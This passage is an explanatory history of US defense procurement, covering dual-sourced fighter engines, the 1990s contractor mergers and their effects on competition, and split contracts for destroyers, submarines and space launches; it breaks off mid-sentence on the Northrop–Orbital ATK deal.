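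On June 23, 2014, an F-35's engine caught fire during takeoff at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida after part of its fan rubbed too hard against the surrounding case. The military grounded the fleet on July 3 and allowed limited flights on July 15 (DoD News, *Navy, Air Force Officials Approve Return to Flight for F-35*, 2014). Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 98 engines in service at the time. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said the fire did not reveal a major design problem, but flight restrictions were to stay until engineers found and corrected the cause.

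The table sets these two groundings beside earlier ones that Woolsey and colleagues list for the B-1B and the AV-8B:

| Aircraft | When | Share of fleet stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | February 2013 | All 51 | About a week |
| F-35 fighter | July 2014 | All, about 100 | 12 days |
| B-1B bomber | December 1990 | All | Until February 1991; the last aircraft returned in April |
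| AV-8B attack jet | Worst of ten events after 2000 | Two-thirds | Up to a year |

The F-35 groundings were short and came before the aircraft was ready for combat, so they did little military harm. But they show that a fault in one engine can ground a whole fleet until inspectors have checked the other engines, even if those turn out to be sound. If half of the F-35s had used the F136 engine, the military could probably have kept flying that half.

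### How separate were the designs?

All of this assumes that the same fault would not affect both engines, which was only partly true for the F-35. The F135 and F136 would have shared the exhaust nozzle and, on the version that lands vertically, the lift fan and the roll posts that keep the aircraft level. A flaw in the lift fan could have grounded every aircraft of that version, whichever engine it had.

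The F100 and F110 came from different companies and had different internal designs, but one Air Force office oversaw both, and both companies used the same new test. It ran an engine on the ground through a compressed version of a lifetime of flying. Camm describes this as a great improvement on the old 150-hour test, which could not detect the slow damage that ruined the F100's blades. But the new test depends on an assumption about how pilots will fly. If pilots had changed their tactics again, both engines might have worn out early.

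Hiring two companies in 1970 might not have prevented the F100's troubles, because a second engine built to the same contract and judged by the same test could easily have had the same weakness. The F110 avoided it partly because General Electric started from an engine with a stricter durability standard and knew what had gone wrong with the F100.

The two engines might also have shared suppliers. Pratt made only about 20 percent of the F100's parts itself. If General Electric had also depended on Ladish for forgings or Fafnir for bearings, the 1979 strikes could have stopped both production lines. General Electric reduced this risk by promising to help find and qualify second sources for its parts. Both engines also needed metals that could survive extreme heat, so a shortage of one alloy might have delayed both.

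The F110 also shared its core with the B-1B's engine. A flaw in that core could have grounded the B-1Bs and many of the F-16s at the same time, though it would not have affected aircraft that used the F100.

Even a small shared risk makes a joint failure much more likely. In the example at the start of this section, two unrelated engines had a 1 percent chance of both failing in the same year. If 2 percentage points of each engine's 10 percent risk came from a shared cause, that chance would rise to about 2.7 percent. The same problem comes up in later debates about AI models with similar training.

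### What later programs chose

In 2016 the Air Force gave General Electric and Pratt contracts of $1.01 billion each to build prototypes of a new adaptive engine that would fit the F-35. Adaptive engines can change the flow of air inside them to favor either thrust or fuel economy. The Air Force wanted at least 25 percent more range and 10 percent more thrust. It chose to accept that the engines would not fit the version of the F-35 that lands vertically, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*.

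In 2023 the Pentagon chose to upgrade the F-35's existing engine, the F135, for about $2.5 billion rather than finish developing a new one for about $6 billion. The upgrade could also serve all three versions of the aircraft. The debate was mostly about performance and cost, but a new engine from General Electric would also have given part of the fleet a second design. The vertical-landing version would still have depended on the F135.

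That dependence continues. Every F-35 engine that Pratt delivered in 2024 was late, the GAO reported in September 2025. At that time, the program had awarded early contracts to modernize the engine and its cooling but had not decided how to manage the work. The Pentagon has awarded Pratt $6.6 billion for more F-35 engines, according to Breaking Defense.

Older fighters still benefit from the 1980s contest. The Air Force's new F-15EX uses the F110, although Pratt powered the original F-15.

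For its next fighter, the Air Force has again paid both companies to develop engines. In January 2025 it raised the limit on each company's contract to $3.5 billion, and two months later it chose Boeing to build the aircraft, the F-47. The engine contracts keep two design teams at work, but they don't commit the Air Force to buying both engines. The Air Force also funded two designs under the 2016 contracts and put neither into production.

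## Why did the Pentagon encourage mergers in 1993, and what did they do?

The Air Force could keep two makers of fighter engines in business in the 1980s because it bought so many engines, but its orders fell by about two-thirds between fiscal years 1986 and 1990. As orders for other weapons fell too, the Pentagon began to worry that it had too many suppliers. In 1993 it encouraged suppliers to merge and agreed to pay part of the cost of merging.

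### The dinner

The defense budget peaked in 1985 and fell 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush, according to Mullins's *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025). For fiscal year 1994, Congress granted President Clinton's request for a further cut of almost 8 percent after inflation. Spending on new weapons seems to have fallen much faster than the total. Eleanor Spector, the Pentagon's director of procurement, spoke of "a 60 percent drop in the budget" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). She presumably meant the procurement budget, since total defense spending fell far less.

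The Pentagon could have cancelled some programs and given the remaining factories enough work, but Congress resisted when Bush's defense secretary, Dick Cheney, tried this. The Clinton administration mostly stretched production over more years instead, so many factories stayed open with less to do.

Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, raised the problem with 20 to 25 industry leaders at a dinner in 1993. Perry used a graph to show them that there were more companies than the budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the others to merge. One of the guests, Norman Augustine of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, named the dinner the "Last Supper".

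Aspin and Perry urged defense companies to merge but let market competition determine which would survive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Perry later said of the companies that would fail, "We will stand by and watch it happen." The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative research institute, slightly overstates the Pentagon's role when it writes that the Pentagon "explicitly directed" its prime contractors to consolidate.

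The guests already knew much of this. In 1992 Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under Bush, had told defense executives that mergers were inevitable and that the Pentagon would not "choose the winners or losers". According to Mullins, the main difference was that Perry wanted the government to help. The Bush administration had thought it should stay out, but Perry feared losing research and production that the military needed.

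### Paying for idle factories

Because many weapons contracts reimburse a supplier's costs, the Pentagon was paying the fixed costs of factories that stood partly idle.

Suppose four companies each have a plant that can make 200 missiles a year. Each plant has fixed costs of $60 million a year, and each missile takes another $500,000 in labor and materials. If the military buys 400 missiles a year and divides the order evenly, each plant makes 100 missiles at a cost of $1.1 million each. If two of the plants close, the other two make 200 missiles each and the cost per missile falls to $800,000, saving a total of $120 million a year.

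The saving comes from closing plants, but a company with only one plant won't close it to benefit its competitors. A merger solves this problem because the combined company can move the work from two half-empty plants into one, but the military also loses a bidder.

Augustine thought the loss was unavoidable. He said in 1996 that the government could have ten weak competitors or two strong ones, but not ten strong ones. His company had by then become part of one of the strong competitors, so he had an interest in this view, but an internal Pentagon study had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. It found that the country needed only two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one maker of bombers instead of three.

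Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief in 1998, said the policy had always been to gain efficiency while keeping competition "in all critical sectors". Having only one bomber maker would seem to conflict with that policy.

### How the government shared the cost

Combining two companies is expensive at first, because the new owner has to close buildings, move machines and lay off workers. The Pentagon had traditionally not let a company charge these costs to defense contracts it took over from another company. In July 1993 the Pentagon began to allow restructuring charges on contracts whose price depended on the company's costs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998). A Pentagon official first had to find that the merger would reduce the Pentagon's overall costs or preserve a critical capability.

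The policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs". In 1994 Congress required a senior official to certify, using audited figures, that the Pentagon would save more than it paid. A later law required the savings to be at least twice the payment, unless the merger preserved a critical capability.

The 1995 merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta was much the largest of the seven that the GAO reviewed. The Pentagon approved the following figures before it paid:

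| Lockheed–Martin Marietta | $ million |
|---|---|
| Total restructuring costs | 686.5 |
| Pentagon's share of the costs | 405.9 |
| Pentagon's share of the savings | 2,675.8 |
| Pentagon's net saving | 2,269.9 |

The company spread its restructuring costs over all its customers, and the Pentagon expected to pay 59 percent. In return, it expected lower overhead to make its contracts cheaper for several years, saving it $6.59 for every dollar it paid. For all seven mergers together, it expected to save $4.81 per dollar, or about $3.3 billion after costs.

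These estimates probably gave the mergers too much credit. At one Lockheed Martin location, $489 million of the savings came from better business practices. Company officials admitted they could have made some of these improvements without a merger, and some were already planned or under way. Pentagon auditors had not considered this when they approved the savings. Even excluding all $489 million, the Pentagon's savings would have been more than five times its costs.

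The savings were also smaller than the company's public claims suggested. Augustine said the merger was saving $1.8 billion a year, most of which would go to the government. The Pentagon certified savings for itself of less than $2.7 billion over the whole period, typically about five years, or roughly half a billion dollars a year.

The mergers also did not shrink the Pentagon's budget. The expected savings from all seven came to about half a percent of its research and procurement budgets from 1993 to 2000, and officials generally ignored the savings when preparing budget requests. When the Pentagon proposed cutting the budgets of two missile programs to reflect savings from a later merger, the Air Force and Navy persuaded it to leave the money in place.

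Other changes could outweigh the savings from a merger, as they did in the B-2 bomber program. After Northrop bought Grumman, it closed Grumman's headquarters, which reduced the corporate overhead charged to the B-2. But the program's overhead rate still rose significantly between 1993 and 1996 because the Air Force planned to buy fewer bombers.

A more serious problem was that the test compared restructuring costs only with restructuring savings. If a merger left the Pentagon with one fewer bidder for the next missile and the price went up, the calculation left out that increase.

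### The mergers, and the one the government stopped

Some large sales came before the dinner. Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business in November 1992, for example. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, identify the five largest deals that leading defense contractors proposed in the years that followed:

| Companies | Announced | Outcome |
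|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | March 1994 | Completed May 1994 |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | August 1994 | Completed March 1995 |
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | December 1996 | Completed August 1997 |
| Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments | January 1997 | Completed December 1997 |
| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | July 1997 | Abandoned July 1998 |

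There were also many smaller deals. David Cooper of the GAO told Congress in March 1998 that 50 defense mergers and acquisitions had taken place "in just the last few years" (*Competitive Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*).

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the antitrust laws, had the power to approve or block a merger, and the Pentagon did not. But the Pentagon was often the only customer, so it was best placed to judge how a merger would affect competition for later contracts. During the 1990s it worked more closely with both agencies, according to GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998).

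Together they attached conditions to several deals. Suppose an aircraft company buys the maker of a radar that its competitor also uses. The radar engineers may know the competitor's plans, so the government might require a "firewall" to keep them from sharing those plans with their new colleagues. In other cases the government made companies sell part of a business, or barred them from enforcing agreements that kept a supplier from working with other bidders.

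The government decided that conditions like these would not be enough in the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The combined company would have received 28 percent of the Pentagon's spending on procurement and research. Northrop Grumman's chief executive, Kent Kresa, promised savings of about $1 billion a year, mostly for government customers. But on March 23, 1998, the Justice Department sued to stop the merger, with the Pentagon's support.

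One of the government's main objections was vertical integration, in which a company that makes a whole aircraft also owns the makers of its parts. Such a company can choose its own radar or electronic defenses even if an outside supplier offers something better. The outside supplier may then leave the business, so other aircraft makers can't buy from it either. The government was especially worried about a near-monopoly in electronic warfare equipment. It asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses, but the company refused. The companies abandoned the merger in July.

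Gansler insisted that the lawsuit did not mean a change of policy. He said the government should stop a merger that would reduce two competitors to one, and otherwise judge each case separately.

### Would the companies have merged anyway?

Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser now at Vanderbilt University, disputes both parts of the usual story, that the dinner caused the mergers and that the mergers ruined the industry. She favors a larger role for government in weapons production and purchasing, but her historical evidence does not depend on that view.

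Suppliers were disappearing well before 1993. Mullins cites a 1989 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which estimated that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, even though the defense budget was rising for most of that period. Foreign competition was driving many American manufacturers out of business, and companies with both commercial and military customers were losing the commercial ones. In shipbuilding, the military accounted for 93 percent of new construction and repair work by 1985.

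Mullins also cites two statistical studies. One, by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, supports the view that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's explicit approval. The other, by Nayantara Hensel, found that the number of defense mergers followed the number of mergers in the whole economy more closely than it followed defense spending.

Some evidence does support the usual story. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) cites a consulting firm's finding that defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when defense spending was falling, but only $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 11, 2001. The timing also fits fairly well. Carril and Duggan find that the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending stayed roughly constant for nine years, then began to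 rise quickly in 1994. But companies throughout the economy were merging at the time, so the timing alone is not enough to tell how much the dinner mattered.

Lower spending did more than the largest mergers to shrink the defense workforce. The seven mergers in the GAO's restructuring review eliminated about 18,000 jobs, or roughly 3 percent of the about 600,000 defense-related industry jobs that the Pentagon estimated would disappear between 1993 and 1998.

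The industry would therefore almost certainly have shrunk even without the dinner, but it might not have ended up with the same few companies. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and protected some from antitrust challenges they deserved. The 1998 lawsuit supports this point because it showed that the government could stop a very large merger when it wanted to, and so had chosen to let the earlier ones go ahead.

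### Counting the suppliers

The Department of Defense's 2022 report counts the American prime contractors in ten categories of weapons:

| Category | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
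| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the decline in the number of contractors had happened by 1998. If a company counts once for each category it was in, the total fell from 62 in 1990 to 31 in 1998, and then to 25 in 2020. The biggest loss after 1998 was in surface ships, which went from five contractors to two.

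These counts are approximate. The GAO found four makers of tactical missiles in March 1998 instead of three, because it included Northrop Grumman. The table leaves out submarines and ammunition, where the GAO found no change in the number of contractors between 1990 and 1998.

Nine of the 13 missile makers that the GAO listed for 1990 were no longer on its list for 1998. At least five of the nine disappeared through deals already mentioned or through Hughes's purchase of General Dynamics' missile business, so mergers clearly reduced the number of suppliers in this category. It is less clear how many of the 13 would have survived on their own.

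The most famous count, repeated in the 2022 report and many other accounts of the period, is that mergers reduced 51 prime contractors to five. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported more precisely in 1998 that five large aerospace and electronics companies consisted of what had been 51 separate companies 14 years earlier. Nearly all of the 51 had been important prime contractors or major subcontractors.

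The "51 to 5" figure therefore seems to count only the companies that were combined into five groups, leaving out competitors that stayed outside them. The magazine's five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Litton. General Dynamics, the fourth-largest defense contractor in 2000, was not among them. The 2022 report also lists five companies, but with General Dynamics in place of Litton.

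The magazine's starting date is also misleading. It counted from about 1984, so its figure includes mergers from the nine years before the dinner. The Heritage Foundation uses a narrower definition of a major prime contractor and finds that the number fell from 15 to five.

"51 to 5" is also a misleading description of how many suppliers the Pentagon could choose from. In 1990 it had 13 makers of tactical missiles and three makers of torpedoes. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, according to Carril and Duggan. That is a large increase, but other companies still received more than two-thirds of the money. Counts by category are much more useful for judging whether the military could find another supplier.

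### Bids and prices

In April 1998 the GAO found "little evidence" that the mergers had harmed current weapons programs. This was weak reassurance, because many of the mergers were very recent. Raytheon, for example, had completed its purchase of Hughes less than four months earlier. The GAO also warned that the Pentagon knew too little about the lower tiers of the industry to notice problems there.

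Carril and Duggan later ran a much better test, using 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from fiscal years 1985 to 2001. They sorted these into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, fuel and medical services. A merger between two aircraft companies should affect the aircraft market far more than the fuel market, so they could compare markets that a merger affected a lot with those it barely affected.

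They measured concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 1, and ten companies of equal size score 0.1. If two companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the score rises by

$$(a+b)^2-(a^2+b^2)=2ab$$

A merger between two companies with 10 percent of the market each would therefore raise the score by 0.02. Carril and Duggan predicted each merger's effect on concentration from the companies' market shares in the three years before it. Using earlier shares matters because a company might also grow by making a better product, which would raise concentration without a merger.

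They estimated that a merger between two companies with 10 percent each would have two effects on a market:

- The share of spending that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after receiving only one bid, would rise by 7 percentage points.
- The share of spending on cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the supplier's costs and add a fee, would rise by 5 percentage points.

The second effect left the government carrying more of the risk of cost overruns. Carril and Duggan also used the blocked Lockheed Martin–Northrop Grumman merger as a check. If their results had come from something peculiar to the markets where companies wanted to merge, this merger should have appeared to have an effect even though it never happened. They report that the check supported their findings.

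The Pentagon awarded 77 percent of its contract actions competitively in 2000, up from 71 percent in 1990. But the study indicates that mergers held competition back in the markets they affected, which a comparison of the two overall figures would not show.

However, Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in what the Pentagon paid. Spending in the markets more affected by mergers fell relative to other markets, and major weapons programs run by merging companies did not become noticeably more expensive than other programs. They suggest that the government's power as the main or only buyer kept the companies from raising prices. A company that overcharges for one missile may hurt its chances of winning the contract for the next.

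This is good evidence against a large, immediate price increase, but it can't rule out a smaller or later one. For most contracts, the data show how much the Pentagon spent but not how many items it bought, so lower spending could mean smaller orders. The data also end in 2001, only four years after the Boeing and Raytheon mergers, and many major weapons take longer than that to develop.

The study gives little support to the promise of large savings either. If merging companies had become much more efficient and passed the savings on, their programs should have become cheaper than other companies' programs, and they did not. But the Pentagon expected to save only about half a percent of its research and procurement budgets, and savings that small would be very hard to detect.

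More recent official reports add little evidence on prices. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher program prices. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2023) found that the Pentagon generally does not check whether the risks it identifies before a merger come true. Without those checks, the Pentagon's records can't show whether mergers raised prices. From 2018 to 2022, the Pentagon assessed an average of 40 defense mergers a year, out of probably about 400. The office responsible for the assessments had two or three employees.

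### New designs

Mergers might also reduce innovation. Two companies that merge may close one of their design teams, leaving the other with one fewer competitor. The Justice Department made a similar argument about electronic warfare equipment in 1998. The Department of Defense's 2022 report lists weaker incentives to innovate among the risks of consolidation but does not measure any effect.

Competing ideas are hard to measure, and the number of companies doesn't reliably show even how many were serious competitors. In 1989 eight companies were making military aircraft of some kind, but the four largest suppliers already had 97 percent of the fighter business, according to Mullins. So some of the companies that disappeared were selling few or no fighters. But a company with a small share could still have had a design team able to win the next contract.

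Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir makes a different claim, that the mergers cut the military off from the most innovative commercial companies. Mullins quotes him calling the "decoupling of commercial innovation from defense" the most important consequence of the dinner. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so it would benefit if the Pentagon bought more from technology companies.

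The order of events does not support Sankar's view. Chrysler sold its defense division in 1982, and by the late 1980s IBM and other companies with many commercial customers were choosing not to compete for Pentagon contracts. In the 1990s the Clinton administration tried hard to bring such companies back. A 1994 law made it easier for the Pentagon to buy commercial products and directed its officials to prefer them.

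Mullins thinks these reforms failed partly because the Pentagon was losing the people who could carry them out. Its purchasing workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. Her explanation is plausible, since judging a new technology takes more skill than reordering an old one, but she does not show that the reforms would have succeeded with a larger workforce.

### Wartime production

The mergers were more directly connected to wartime capacity, because their purpose was to close spare factories. Augustine said the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta eliminated 14 million square feet of unneeded factory space. Once a company has sold a building and its workers have found other jobs, it can't quickly get them back to make more missiles.

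The Pentagon gave up much of this capacity on purpose. Gansler argued in 1998 that a future war would probably be over before a factory could build many more aircraft, ships or tanks. He thought the military would still need faster production of munitions and spare parts in an emergency. But he hoped factories making both civilian and military goods could provide most of the extra output, so the Pentagon would not have to pay for idle factories.

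By 2018 Lockheed Martin and Raytheon together received about 97 percent of the Pentagon's spending on missiles and munitions, according to Defense News' *Efforts underway to resuscitate weapons supply chain* (2018). Both companies were expanding their factories, but their suppliers often could not keep up. As the United States tried to replace weapons it had sent to Ukraine, Pentagon official Halimah Najieb-Locke said the smaller number of contractors "impacts everybody's ability to ramp production", according to Thropp's *Concerns Over Defense Industry Consolidation's Impact on Production Capability* (2023).

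The decline in ammunition factories suggests that much of the lost capacity would have disappeared without any mergers. The GAO found no change in the number of ammunition contractors between 1990 and 1998, but Mullins reports that contractor facilities for making munitions fell from 163 to 69 between 1990 and 2001, and government facilities from 28 to 13. The two sources may define the industry differently, and their dates don't match exactly.

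Mullins blames the way the government buys weapons. Companies that compete on cost get rid of spare capacity and keep few parts in stock, and Pentagon contracts seldom pay them to keep more of either. The government had also spent decades closing its own ammunition plants or turning them over to private companies. The Army's head of ordnance warned in 1955 that private owners would not maintain plants that made no profit in peacetime.

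Shortages of parts are even harder to blame on mergers between prime contractors. The finding that 98 percent of lower-tier munitions suppliers were single or sole sources dates from fiscal year 2020, and without a comparable figure for 1990, we can't tell whether the mergers made this dependence worse. A merged company might have dropped one of two suppliers to save money, but many parts may have had only one supplier all along. In the 1980s, the military already could not build the Navy's Sparrow missile without 16 foreign-made parts.

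The missiles chapter of the Department of Defense's *Industrial Capabilities Report to Congress* for 2020 offers an explanation for single sources, though it does not give the 98 percent figure. The Pentagon buys relatively few missiles, so it relies on one supplier for many materials and components. Orders rise in wartime and fall afterwards, which makes investing in extra capacity risky for a company. The department's 2022 report adds that the armed services often postpone missile purchases when money is short, which drives suppliers out of the market.

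Demanding requirements can have the same effect. Makers of cast and forged metal parts told the Pentagon that its orders were small and irregular but often required unusual materials and equipment. Few companies will buy equipment such as a special furnace for an order that may not be repeated.

The market for ammonium perchlorate, the rocket chemical that exploded near Las Vegas in 1988, lost suppliers in this way. According to the Department of Defense, they left because demand was low and irregular, especially after the space shuttle program ended. The Pentagon considered making the chemical in a government-owned plant but found that this would not be cost-effective.

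## How can a government keep suppliers alive when orders are few?

The makers of ammonium perchlorate left the market because the military's orders were small and irregular. A government could keep such suppliers in business by buying more than it needs, but this is usually too expensive. It can instead divide its orders among suppliers, promise each a share for several years, stop them from buying one another, or pay for factories directly. The United States has done all four since the 1990s.

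### Dividing destroyers between two shipyards

The US Navy has bought one to three Arleigh Burke destroyers a year since fiscal year 2010, at a current price of about $2.7 billion each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2025). General Dynamics builds them at Bath Iron Works in Maine, and Huntington Ingalls builds them at its Ingalls yard in Mississippi. Bath builds little else, so it might not survive losing several years of orders to Ingalls.

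The Navy therefore makes sure that both yards get work. In 2009, when switching from the larger Zumwalt destroyer back to the Arleigh Burke, it signed an agreement that gave Bath all three Zumwalts and Ingalls the first of the new Arleigh Burkes. For its 2023 contracts, it let only the two yards bid, under a legal exception for industrial mobilization, according to a contract notice reproduced by HigherGov.

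A yard that is sure of a ship has little reason to offer a low price. Since 1996 the Navy has dealt with this through a method called "profit related to offers", according to NAVSEA's *DDG 51 Class Ship Construction Contract Awards Announced* (2011), a press release from the command that buys the Navy's ships. The yards compete for profit instead of for ships. Suppose two yards will each get one ship and expect it to cost $700 million. If the Navy allows the lower bidder a 12 percent profit and the higher bidder 6 percent, the higher bidder still gets its ship but earns about $42 million less. The contracts also make the yards share any cost overrun. A yard that has to pay half of a $40 million overrun loses $20 million of its profit.

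In 2011 Bath won a contract for one destroyer at $679.6 million and Ingalls won one at $697.6 million. As the lower bidder, Bath also got an option for another ship. A few months earlier, Ingalls had received $783.6 million for a destroyer outside that competition. Ingalls's price therefore fell by 11 percent, although the earlier price probably included the cost of restarting production.

By 2018 the yards were competing mainly over how many ships each would build. Ingalls won six for $5.1 billion and Bath won four for $3.9 billion, according to NAVSEA's *Navy Awards DDG 51 FY18-22 Multiyear Procurement Contracts* (2018). The contracts averaged $851 million per ship at Ingalls and $976 million at Bath. If Ingalls could have built Bath's four ships at its own average price, the Navy would have saved about $500 million out of $9 billion.

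This is only a rough measure of what the second yard cost. The ships' schedules differed, and Ingalls might have needed more workers and equipment to build all ten. It would also have had much less reason to bid low the next time.

The Navy also had the yards compete for any extra ships Congress funded. In their 2018 bids, the yards could offer prices that reflected the efficiency of building two ships in a year instead of one, according to USNI News' *Ingalls Shipbuilding Wins Contract for 3rd DDG in FY 2020* (2020). Defense Daily's *Bath Iron Works Nabs $911 Million Award* reported that Bath won one of these extra ships for $911 million. That was less than the average for its first four. Ingalls won another in 2020.

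Ordering several years' ships together made it more affordable to split the orders between yards. The Navy estimated that its multiyear contracts saved $700 million on the ten ships compared with buying them one year at a time. It could have saved much of this with a single yard too, but a yard with only four ships to build particularly needs to know when the work will come.

Having two yards protects only part of the destroyer supply. The yards' contracts cover roughly a third of what the Navy pays for a ship. Raytheon makes the main radar for the current version, and Lockheed Martin leads work on every ship's combat system. A long stoppage at either company could delay destroyers at both yards.

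### Two yards for every submarine

In the 1990s the Navy expected to buy only about one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, which was too few to keep two yards building complete boats. In 1997 General Dynamics' Electric Boat and the Newport News shipyard, now part of Huntington Ingalls, agreed to build each boat together and split the profit about equally.

Each yard makes certain sections of every submarine. This preserves much of the learning that is normally lost when an order is split, because a yard that always builds the bow gets practice on every submarine in the production run. The yards take turns building the reactor compartment and doing the final assembly, so both keep the skills they would need to build a nuclear submarine alone.

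But neither yard can take work from the other by offering a lower price, so the Navy relies on sharing cost overruns with the yards and on examining their costs. It also pays for two assembly yards and for moving huge sections between them. Nobody knows exactly how much this adds to the cost, because no yard has built the class alone.

The arrangement is also a poor defense against interruptions. A long strike at either yard would eventually stop production of every submarine, since each boat needs sections from both. Since 2011 the Navy has generally ordered two boats a year, but from 2022 the yards completed only about 1.2 boats' worth of work a year. Shortages of workers and parts explain much of the shortfall, but the Navy also could not shift a delayed yard's sections to the other yard, which had no experience making them.

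### Reserving shares of military launches

In the mid-1990s the Air Force planned to choose one company to develop a new family of rockets to launch its satellites. It then decided to keep two, because it expected commercial customers to buy enough launches to support both. In 1998 it gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each to help develop the Delta IV and the Atlas V. It also ordered 19 launches from Boeing and nine from Lockheed.

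The commercial orders never came in the expected numbers. In 2006 the companies combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Pentagon supported the merger because ULA would keep both rockets flying. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought the merger would harm competition but accepted it with conditions, such as requiring ULA to treat all satellite makers equally.

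The military now had two rocket designs under one owner. If a fault grounded the Atlas, the military could still launch many satellites on the Delta, but it had no other supplier to ask for a better price. By the early 2010s it was paying ULA roughly $1 billion a year to keep its launch sites and staff ready, on top of the price of each launch.

The Air Force did not create ULA's eventual competitor. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket with private money and help from NASA, which gave it a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to carry cargo to the space station. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force, which was buying launches from ULA, for the right to compete for them. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 in 2015. ULA did not bid on a navigation satellite launch the next year, and the Air Force awarded it to SpaceX for $82.7 million, about 40 percent less than officials had expected to pay.

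The Air Force then started reserving shares of its launches for more than one company. In 2020 it promised ULA 60 percent and SpaceX 40 percent of a group of more than 30 launches planned for fiscal years 2022 to 2027 (Strout 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*). By then ULA had begun developing a cheaper rocket, the Vulcan, for which the Air Force had agreed to pay up to $967 million.

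In April 2025 the ranking of the winners changed, and Blue Origin won a share for the first time. The contract values below come from the U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025).

| Company | Expected missions | Share of missions | Contract value ($ billion) | Average per mission ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | 52% | 5.92 | 212 |
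| ULA | 19 | 35% | 5.37 | 282 |
| Blue Origin | 7 | 13% | 2.39 | 341 |

Fortune (2025) puts the shares at about 60 percent for SpaceX and 40 percent for ULA, but this leaves out Blue Origin's seven missions. If SpaceX had flown all 54 missions at its own average price, the government would have paid about $2.3 billion less. This probably overstates the cost of having three suppliers, because some satellites are much harder to launch than others and SpaceX might have charged more without competitors.

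The first assignments show a similar difference. SpaceX received seven missions for $845.8 million and ULA received two for $427.6 million, according to Space Systems Command (2025), the part of the Space Force that buys launches. ULA's missions therefore cost 77 percent more on average. Blue Origin had to wait until fiscal year 2026 for its first opportunity.

By November 2026 all three suppliers were in some difficulty. *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) reports that only the first and third of the five flights of ULA's Vulcan had gone as planned. On the second and fourth, nozzles on the solid-fuel boosters malfunctioned, though the satellites still reached their orbits. In February the military stopped using the Vulcan for national security missions. On November 15 a Vulcan failed to put 40 Amazon satellites into orbit, the first total failure in ULA's history.

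Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its launchpad in May. The company hoped to fly again in January 2027, but the rocket still needed more successful flights before it could carry national security satellites, according to *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026).

That left SpaceX, which made 85 percent of American launches in 2025, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported that in October the Space Force moved six launches from the Vulcan to SpaceX. But SpaceX is replacing the Falcon 9 with Starship, a much larger rocket that many military satellites don't fit. It recently declined three military missions, and no other company offered to take them, according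 to Politico's account as retold in Boggioni's *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (2026).

The suppliers are also less independent than they appear in the table. ULA buys the Vulcan's main engines from Blue Origin, which uses the same type in New Glenn. In its early findings, ULA attributed the November failure to the fuel supply to the engines. If the engines themselves had been at fault, the military might have lost two of its three suppliers at once.

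For less demanding missions, the Space Force reserves no shares of the work. Companies compete for each order, and new ones can join. In July 2026 the Space Force admitted Impulse Space and Relativity Federal (Novelly, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*, 2026). It also raised the spending limit on its contracts with seven companies from $5.6 billion to $17 billion (Edwards, *Space Force Raises NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Contract Ceiling to $17B*, 2026).

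These newcomers are unlikely to end the shortage soon. Quilty Space, a market research firm whose figures Novelly reports, found that even established rocket makers typically made their first launch two to four years late. New companies averaged fewer than three launches a year in their first five years.

### Policing the sale of rocket-motor makers

The boosters that malfunctioned on the Vulcan came from Northrop Grumman. In the mid-1990s six American companies made large solid rocket motors. By 2017 only Aerojet Rocketdyne and Orbital ATK were left, and Northrop agreed to buy Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion, which brought it into the business.

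Northrop also wanted to build complete missiles, so it would be selling motors to its own competitors. It might charge them too much or deliver late. The FTC approved the purchase in June 2018 on three main conditions:

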